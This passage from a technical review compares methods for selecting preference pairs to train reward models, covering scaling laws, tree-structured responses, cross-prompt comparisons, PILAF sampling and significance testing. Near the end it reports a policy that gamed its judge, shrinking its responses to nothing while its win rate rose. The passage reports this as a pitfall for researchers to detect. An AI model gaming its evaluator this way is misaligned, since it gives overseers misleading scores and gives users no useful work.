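So more data can improve a reward model on sources it wasn't trained on, at least when the base model is large enough and the test has right answers. The results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the loss can fall without changing which response scores higher. Forum votes are also free labels, so the study doesn't show that more annotations are worth buying.

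The source of the data still mattered. With 800,000 pairs from each forum and a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% for StackExchange, 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, so StackExchange's range of topics can't explain much of its advantage. Its voters may be more careful, though the experiment didn't test this.

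Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how quickly the benefit of additional comparisons should grow. They measure the true reward that a language model gains when developers optimise it against the trained reward model. If M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, the gain is roughly proportional to

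√min(log M, K).

The dependence on log M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. Suppose the true rewards of the responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Even with perfect labels, the language model can do no better than choose the best of those 2M responses, whose reward is on average at most σ√(2 log(2M)) above the mean. If only a share p of responses suits a given prompt, the limit becomes σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The restriction on movement sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), and the lower of the two applies.

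Growth this slow is easy to mistake for a plateau. If K isn't the constraint, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 3.7%, and going to 100,000 raises it by 12%. Slow growth may explain some of the flat RewardBench curves, but not the ones that fell. If K is the lower limit, more labels add nothing until developers allow the language model to move further.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with up to 300,000 comparisons, using 300 separate pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and measured the gains. The reward models being trained had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than growth proportional to M or to its square root. It also held with noisy labels and for best-of-N.

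The theory assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, which excludes active selection. It also treats all rewards as independent, so a label provides no information about similar responses, whereas a real reward model relies on such transfer.

### How comparisons connect responses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why a reward model has to apply what it learns from one pair to others. On Chatbot Arena, 130 language models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 each, which is plenty for estimating one score per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in one comparison, so 10,000 responses have only 5,000 comparisons between them. Estimating a separate score for each of N responses from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log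 N comparisons, or about 92,000 here if we ignore constants. Without features shared across responses, a comparison would give no information about responses outside its pair.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these connections as a graph. Each possible response to a prompt is a node. An edge joins two responses if an annotator has compared them, or if pretraining has made the model likely to score them in a related way. The model estimates the gap between two responses along a path from one to the other, and every edge on the path adds uncertainty.

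Suppose nobody has compared responses U and V, but U resembles W, V resembles Z, and an annotator has compared W with Z. If each resemblance has a variance of 0.5, the comparison has a variance of 1, and the errors are independent, the estimated gap between U and V has a variance of 2. If the only path linking U to V includes one more comparison and one more resemblance, the variance is 3.5. The average of this variance over all pairs of responses, which Qiu and colleagues call the mean inference distance, measures how well the whole dataset supports generalisation.

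The account assumes that training approximates ideal statistical inference on the graph. It also assumes that annotators report how strongly they prefer a response, so it fits binary labels less well than detailed ratings.

### Responses that branch from a common beginning

Qiu and colleagues use the graph to compare two ways of producing responses. Usually, developers generate each response independently. The alternative is a tree.

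1. Generate a complete response to the prompt and divide it into segments.
2. Return to the end of one of the segments and generate a different continuation from there.
3. Repeat until every branching point has the planned number of continuations.
4. Draw random pairs of complete responses from the tree, and have annotators compare them.

An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Information Structures in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), illustrates this with the problem 2 × 13 − 12 ÷ 4. In the tree, two responses can share the correct first step, 2 × 13 = 26, and differ at the division, where one gives 3 and the other 8. Independent responses might make different mistakes, one in the multiplication and the other in the division, and a label doesn't show which mistake decided the comparison. The tree thus tends to produce pairs like A, whose responses have much in common.

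The theoretical result depends on how varied the task is. Divide all possible responses into m groups of similar size, and consider the average uncertainty between two responses in the same group. Qiu and colleagues call a task highly varied if this uncertainty falls in proportion to m^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1. Suppose also that inferences from resemblance alone never become more precise than some fixed level. For n comparisons, the upper bounds on the mean inference distance are then proportional to

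- independent responses: (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α · log log n)
- tree: (log n)^(2α) / n^α

The tree's bound is lower by a factor of (log n)^(1−α) / log log n, which approaches log n / log log n when α is close to zero. If resemblance becomes almost exact, independent responses have the lower bound instead. In less varied tasks, the bounds are the same. Qiu and colleagues conclude that trees are most useful for varied tasks with few labels.

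The advantage is small for realistic datasets. With 20,000 comparisons and α = 0.5, the factor is 1.4, ignoring constants. With α = 0.8 it is 0.7, so the tree's bound is worse until the dataset is much larger. A lower upper bound also doesn't prove the uncertainty itself is lower.

The experiments covered three tasks with about 20,000 pairs per method. GPT-4 labelled the pairs. Qiu and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, used it to train language models with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

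| Task | Win rate of the tree method over independent responses | Change in text to read per response |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation (HH-RLHF) | 74% | −26% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 63% | −25% |
| Dialogue summaries (DialogSum) | 58% | −1% |
| Average | 65% | −21% |

The last column assumes that annotators can skip the opening that both responses share, which makes labelling faster for long answers. The tree method also did better when Qiu and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several responses for further training. Its advantage grew with the number of responses, up to 512, while the other reward model hardly benefited from more responses.

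GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the verdicts, so its biases could affect both. Qiu and colleagues report the same conclusion, though, when they compare against ground-truth labels. The experiments also don't test the graph theory, because they don't measure the uncertainty along paths. The simpler explanation, that responses with a common beginning differ in fewer irrelevant ways, predicts the same improvement.

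### Comparing responses to different prompts

Trees add connections among the responses to one prompt. Annotators could also connect prompts by choosing between responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows this. The reward model needs only the features of two prompt-response pairs and a label.

Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale, which comparisons within a single prompt can't do. Best-of-N doesn't need a common scale because it only ranks responses to the same prompt, so any benefit there has to come from better features or more reliable labels.

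Sun and colleagues used open-source reward models to simulate annotators who make errors more often as the reward gap shrinks. They used the two parts of HH-RLHF, responses from six language models, and 40,000 comparisons per reward model. Cross-prompt comparisons gave clearly better results in a best-of-500 test.

To find out why, they generated ten responses per prompt and built two kinds of same-prompt pairs. Training on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When the pairs contained the best and worst responses, cross-prompt comparisons lost most of their advantage but did no evident harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had average reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that the problem is common in practice.

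Shen, Sun and Ton also tested their eight selection rules with cross-prompt comparisons, which raise the number of possible comparisons in each round from thousands to millions. All eight rules became more efficient in most cases, and the label entropy rule gained the most. This is likely because two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often similar texts, while responses to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ a lot. The label entropy rule then selects pairs that are both uncertain and far apart, which is what makes the determinant large.

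No person made any of these comparisons. The simulations assume that an annotator's reliability depends only on the reward gap, whether or not the prompts match. That may not hold for people, who might find it hard to say whether a correct proof is better than a kind reply to someone in distress, or whether an adequate answer to a hard question is better than a perfect answer to an easy one. They would also have to read two prompts for each comparison instead of one.

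A modest loss of reliability would greatly reduce the information in each label. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time when comparing responses to the same prompt, a label provides 0.19 bits. If they do so only 65% of the time when comparing responses to different prompts, a label provides 0.07 bits, and a team would need almost three times as many labels for the same information. The simulated annotators may also be unrealistic if their reward models learned only from same-prompt pairs, because no human preference would have determined how they score one prompt's responses relative to another's.

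The safer conclusion is that same-prompt pairs need more contrast. A team can increase it by generating more responses to each prompt and choosing among them. Cross-prompt comparisons are worth testing in a small trial with real annotators before wider use. Annotators can also rate every response on a common scale, as they did for HelpSteer2, which links responses to different prompts without anyone comparing them directly.

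### Choosing where the responses come from

All of these measures take the responses as given, but a team that is still collecting data can choose which model writes them. The choice matters most when developers gather new labels partway through training, because they have both a partly trained language model (the current policy) and the reference model it started from. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) propose mixing the two. The current policy writes both responses for a randomly chosen half of the prompts, and two altered versions of it write one response each for the rest.

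A language model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, before converting these numbers into probabilities. If h is the logit from the current policy and h_ref the one from the reference model, the altered versions use

- the more advanced version: (1 + β)h − β·h_ref
- the more conservative version: (1 − β)h + β·h_ref

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If training has raised a token's logit from 1 to 2 and β is 0.1, one version uses 2.1, slightly exaggerating the change, and the other uses 1.9, slightly reducing it. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the rule changes nothing.

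Feng and colleagues call the rule optimal in two senses. First, minimising the DPO loss on the labels moves the policy in the same direction as maximising the objective (the true reward minus the penalty), apart from a second-order error. Without this sampling rule, the two directions can differ. Second, the labels determine the parameters most precisely in the directions that affect the objective most.

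Both results depend on how often the rule produces each kind of pair. In the rule's exact form, sampling and weighting together multiply the influence a pair would have under ordinary sampling by a factor proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's predicted probability for the label. The factor for a pair with a gap of 2 is 2.4 times the factor for a toss-up. This cancels the p(1 − p) in the Fisher information, which would otherwise make clear pairs count for less than they do in the objective.

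The proofs assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds, and the one on precision also assumes that the policy can represent the true reward. They apply to a version of the method with extra weights and normalising constants, which the practical version drops. They don't rule out a better sampling rule.

Feng and colleagues tested the practical method with Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from HH-RLHF. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and scored the final policies. They collected new pairs for all prompts at once before training on them in the iterative setting, and at every training step in the online setting. Higher reward and lower divergence from the reference model are better.

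| Source of the two responses | Iterative, reward | Iterative, divergence | Online, reward | Online, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy for both | −10.16 | 35.20 | −4.96 | 21.50 |
| Best and worst of eight, ranked by the policy's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −5.54 | 12.35 |
| Current policy and reference model, with a modified loss | −10.51 | 22.86 | −6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −4.88 | 15.42 |

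PILAF had the highest reward in both settings but not the lowest divergence. It still came first after subtracting the penalty of 0.1 per unit of divergence, with −12.30 against −12.80 for the next best method in the iterative setting and −6.42 against −6.77 online. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and therefore fewer labels. Generating a pair takes about one and a half times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because the altered versions run both models. That is less than generating eight responses takes, and human labels usually cost far more than either.

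Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only 8-billion-parameter models with simulated labels. Their main experiments also trained policies with DPO, not separate reward models. The pairs from two Qwen models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* showed that data that helps one kind of training may not help the other. PILAF takes all its responses from variants of one policy, so it seems best suited to improving that policy. A reward model that has to judge many language models probably needs responses from many of them.

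## Checking whether a score predicts generalisation

Every score described so far implies that a reward model trained on high-scoring pairs will rank new responses better than one trained on an equal number of other pairs. A team with a labelled dataset can test this before paying for more labels. It hides the labels and uses the score to choose which ones to reveal, then compares a reward model trained on those pairs with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

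### A fair comparison with random pairs

1. Fix the labelling budget, say 5,000 labels. Count every label the method needs, including those that train a first reward model to compute the scores.
2. Set aside test pairs at random. From the rest, spend the budget once on the highest-scoring pairs and once on random pairs, and train a reward model on each set.
3. Repeat with several random seeds and at least two base models, drawing a new random sample each time.
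4. Test every reward model on the held-out pairs, on pairs from a different source, and by best-of-N.
5. Check whether the two training sets differ in response length, topic or label noise. If they do, train on a second random sample that matches the selected pairs in these respects.

The test pairs have to be random because pairs chosen by the score would resemble the selected training pairs and favour that training set. Training settings can also favour one set. Malik and colleagues found that a second pass over the data sometimes helps, so a team should tune the number of passes for both sets or for neither.

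The check should include several base models because the base model can matter more than the data. In the same experiments, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better at maths than Llama-based ones with 70 billion parameters. A rule that improves maths performance with a weak base model may not improve it with a strong one.

RewardBench 2 is a reasonable choice for the different source because its creators checked its prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. For best-of-N, every reward model should choose from the same stored responses, as in Zhao and Jun's test.

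Step 5 checks whether a simpler property, such as length or label noise, explains the score's advantage. Suppose the selected responses average 400 words and the random ones 250. If the selected pairs beat the plain random sample but not the one matched for length, the score works, but selecting by word count would work as well. To compare label noise, a second annotator can relabel a few hundred pairs from each set. The unmatched comparison is still necessary because matching can remove a real benefit. If a score is useful because it finds clean labels, it will have no advantage over a sample with equally clean labels.

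Some studies instead correlate the average score of whole datasets with the results of training on them, as *DCRM* did. This is weaker evidence, because datasets also differ in their prompts, their annotators and the models that wrote the responses, and any of these could explain the result. Each dataset also counts as only one observation, however many pairs it contains. With ten datasets, a correlation of 0.59 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.89. A relationship between datasets also may not hold among the pairs within one dataset. For example, careful annotators might produce a dataset with large reward gaps and excellent labels, even if the pairs with the largest gaps teach the least.

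### How large a gain has to be

If a reward model ranks 75% of 3,000 test pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 3,000), or 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models, tested on separate sets of 3,000 pairs, is √2 times as large, or 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval around a one-point gain is therefore −1.2 to 3.2 points, which includes zero, so the gain could be due to chance. Each model would need about 29,400 test pairs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain at the 5% significance level.

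Testing both models on the same pairs helps a great deal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B).

Only the preference pairs that the two models rank differently affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 300 of the 3,000 pairs, and the model trained on selected pairs is right on 165 of these and the other on 135. The gain is still one point, but its standard error is now 0.58 points. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

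| How the two models are tested | Standard error of the difference | Smallest gain that 3,000 pairs reliably detect | Test pairs needed for a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| On separate pairs | 1.1 | 3.1 | 29,400 each |
| On the same pairs, disagreeing on 20% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 15,700 |
| On the same pairs, disagreeing on 10% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7,800 |
| On the same pairs, disagreeing on 5% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3,900 |

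The standard error therefore depends on which two models are compared. This is why *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that a single error bar per model generally can't be used for every comparison on a leaderboard.

These figures assume independent test pairs, but many preference datasets contain several pairs per prompt. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accuracy on part of a benchmark is also less certain than accuracy on the whole. RewardBench 2 has 183 maths prompts, so an accuracy of 70% on them has a standard error of 3.4 points.

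Even a perfect paired test compares only two trained models, but the team wants to compare two ways of choosing pairs. Another seed or random sample would produce different models. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, three runs per group give a standard error of 0.8 points for the difference. With so few runs, the difference has to reach about 2.3 points to be significant, compared with 0.9 points for ten runs per group. Zhao and Jun could run 50 seeds because they trained only a linear scoring layer.

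### What accuracy misses

A reward model can miss much of what it could have learned from its labels and still lose only a little accuracy. Shen and colleagues showed this in 2024 by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of peak held-out accuracy that reward models kept when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Training data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
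|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 92.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6 | 94.4 | 84.9 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets extremely noise invariant. As with the saturation curves, guessing inflates these percentages, because it already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 79% of that leaves it at 55%, with about a quarter of its improvement over guessing. But most of the losses are much smaller, and results on RewardBench were similar.

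Accuracy holds up because random flips rarely change which response is more likely to win. If the first response wins with probability p, flipping 30% of the labels changes this to 0.3 + 0.4p. For the invented pair B, 0.88 becomes 0.65, and the reward gap falls from 2 to 0.63. For pair A, 0.55 becomes 0.52. The better response still wins more often in both pairs, so a model with enough data ranks them correctly, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues also saw the probabilities from real reward models move towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels.

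The flipped labels still remove most of the effective sample size. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for policies in which n labels with a random error rate of ε count as n(1 − 2ε)² clean ones. At 30% errors, 10,000 labels count as 1,600 clean ones. A reward model trained on many similar pairs may lose little accuracy, since a fraction of them teaches it most of what the full set does. This redundancy can't be the full explanation, because HH-RLHF saturated early but lost the most accuracy with three of the four base models. Shen and colleagues suspect that its labels were noisier to begin with.

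Calibration is not a safe substitute for accuracy, because it measures whether outcomes predicted with, for example, 70% confidence happen 70% of the time. A model that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error if the order of the responses is random. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels reduced the average calibration error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086, probably because the original model was overconfident.

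The log-likelihood of held-out labels reflects both ranking and confidence. Suppose two reward models are each right on 75% of the pairs, but one always gives its preferred response a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.52. The first provides 0.19 bits per label and the second 0.03. Multiplying all of the second model's gaps by a constant would remove this difference, so a team should fit such a constant for each model before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't fully undo the effect of noise, because noise reduces the gap on B to 31% of its original size and the gap on A to 40%, and one constant can't restore both.

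Smaller gaps can matter when the reward model trains a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N but can train a worse policy than a less accurate one. Malik and colleagues also cite its finding that the outcome of training depends on how much the scores vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt. A selection method that removes bad labels could therefore improve policy training while barely changing accuracy.

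### A test in which random selection held its own

The most thorough negative result so far comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They studied online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses, a judge model labels some pairs of them, and the policy trains on these labels. They compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a two-step rule:

1. Keep the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that the policy gives its own responses low probabilities.
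2. Among the responses to these prompts, choose the pairs with the largest reward gap according to the policy itself.

The policies were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each. The six judges were GPT-5, two smaller versions of GPT-5, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, a safety reward model called Beaver, and a small DeBERTa reward model included as a weak judge.

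Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge rated the trained policy's responses above those of the starting policy. To check general ability, they also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They tested 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three seeds for each method. The table shows seven of the combinations, chosen to illustrate the range of results.

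| Task | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, selected (%) | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 92.5 | 72.0 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
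| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.6 | 61.5 | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Selection brought no consistent gain. Random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. On one GPU, choosing a batch and training on it took 181 seconds with the rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time was hard to justify because the judges' labels cost little. With human annotators, three minutes of computing might cost less than a few labels.

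The strongest argument for selection is that it sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. With Gemma 2B on harmlessness, random pairs lowered benchmark accuracy by 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, while selected pairs left it almost unchanged. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may reduce the variation between runs when training is fragile. But selected pairs could also lead to a collapse where random pairs didn't, as with Llama and the DeBERTa judge on UltraFeedback. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with selected pairs. The large standard deviations suggest that one run out of three usually caused the fall, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

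Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain to pretraining, which leaves little for selection to add, and to the policy's own responses, which already provide useful pairs. Their experiments don't isolate either cause. The rule could also explain the result, because its second step favours pairs like B, which the policy already ranks with confidence. The result is therefore weak evidence about rules that select pairs by what a model has yet to learn.

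Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection rule and no policy above 7 billion parameters. They also trained policies with DPO rather than training separate reward models. Other rules have had positive results. D-optimal design, Zhao and Jun's sign-based rule and the best methods of Melikidze and colleagues beat random selection, and pairing responses by DCRM mostly beat the usual pairing. Zhou and Biyik found that information gain was the most reliable of the three rules they tested.

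Xu and colleagues also compared methods on reasoning problems, giving each method 300 labels per round over four rounds of DPO. GPT-5 supplied the labels and could see the correct answers. The table shows the policies' final accuracy in percent.

| Policy | Task | Before training | Random | Entropy | Preference certainty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 23.53 | 34.57 | 36.56 | 37.28 | 39.41 |
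| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 4.62 | 12.07 | 12.94 | 11.08 | 13.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | WebInstruct | 7.69 | 9.62 | 10.11 | 14.53 | 14.87 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 88.39 | 93.57 | 94.02 | 94.03 | 94.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH | 69.17 | 70.89 | 70.14 | 70.52 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | WebInstruct | 35.92 | 44.12 | 47.83 | 51.25 | 52.48 |

The combined rule beat random selection in five of the six cases. Both teams cite the same 2024 method as the source of their rules, but Oh and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest gaps, while Xu and colleagues describe choosing those on which the policy is least confident. These rules can lead to opposite selections, which may explain some of the disagreement.

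Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less for stronger base models, and choosing dissimilar pairs likewise made little difference to reward models with a billion parameters or more. But on WebInstruct, a set of physics problems, the stronger Qwen model gained 8 points more from the combined rule than from random pairs. On GSM8K it started at 88%, which left little room for any method to do better than the others. The benefit of selection may therefore depend more on how much a model can still learn about the task than on its general strength.

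### Whether a score holds for another model

Datasets often outlast the models that helped to select them. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) reports a case in which an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, did worse when trained on examples that either of two other models had selected than when trained on random examples. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023), however, concludes that selected datasets generally transfer well between pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Neither study used preference pairs, and *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that researchers rarely test for such transfer.

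In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the best preference pairs for one model may not be the best for another, even when the two share an architecture and pretraining. They split a fine-tuning dataset into two parts by content and trained a copy of Gemma 2B on each. They then split the preference data into three subsets in the same way and trained both copies on each subset with DPO. The subset that produced the highest win rate for the second copy produced the lowest for the first.

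Lin and colleagues' result shows that the value of data depends on the model, but they didn't test whether a score transfers. They compared subsets with different content, and a score could still rank the pairs within each subset similarly for both copies.

Lin and colleagues' own selection method uses the model that will be trained. It resembles the determinant of the Fisher information, but omits the factor p(1 − p) and replaces the feature difference with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. As in the influence calculations for reward models, a random projection compresses the gradients, here to 8,192 numbers. In each round, the method selected 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. They report higher average rewards than with random selection or two earlier methods, for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B on summaries and long answers. They add that the methods perform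 more similarly on larger models and very noisy data.

Length affected this score too. Scaling all gradients to the same size improved the results on long answers but made little difference on summaries, which vary less in length. Lin and colleagues say in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Either way, the effect of scaling is a good reason for a team to compare the lengths of selected and random responses.

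To test transfer directly, a team can compute scores with two models, then train both models on each selection and on a random sample. If each model improves only when trained on the pairs it selected itself, the team has to recompute the scores whenever it changes its base model. A first check that takes less compute is to compare the two models' top 10% of pairs. If the scores were unrelated, the two sets would have about a tenth of their pairs in common. A much larger overlap would suggest that the selection might transfer.

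### When a model stands in for the annotators

Most of these experiments used a model to label responses, because people can't label new ones after every round of training. Lin and colleagues used the same public reward model to label their training data and to judge the resulting policies, which again favours policies that imitate the reward model.

In a run by Oh and colleagues with Gemma 2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. Anyone who checked only the win rate, and not the benchmarks or the responses, would have thought the run had succeeded.

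The choice of judge can also change whether a selection rule appears to beat random selection. On UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, random pairs gave higher average win rates than selected pairs for all three smaller policies, by 11 to 37 points. With the Skywork judge, selected pairs gave higher win rates for the same policies, by 3 to 19 points. The Skywork differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but the result would have seemed clear with either judge alone.

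Labels simulated with a single reward model also leave out much of what makes human labels difficult to use. Human annotators can disagree on pairs like C, get tired, or miss a wrong step because the text is long. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about as useful without the correct answers as with them, and concluded that strong language models can replace human annotators. But their problems have objective answers, and no person labelled any of the pairs.

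Using a separate judge for the final test, as Zhao and Jun did, reduces the risk of rewarding imitation, though the two models may still share biases. A team can also check the simulated labels by having people label a few hundred selected pairs and the same number of random ones. If people agree with the simulated labels on 75% of the random pairs but only 60% of the selected ones, the rule favours pairs on which the simulation is less reliable. With 500 pairs in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so a 15-point gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.
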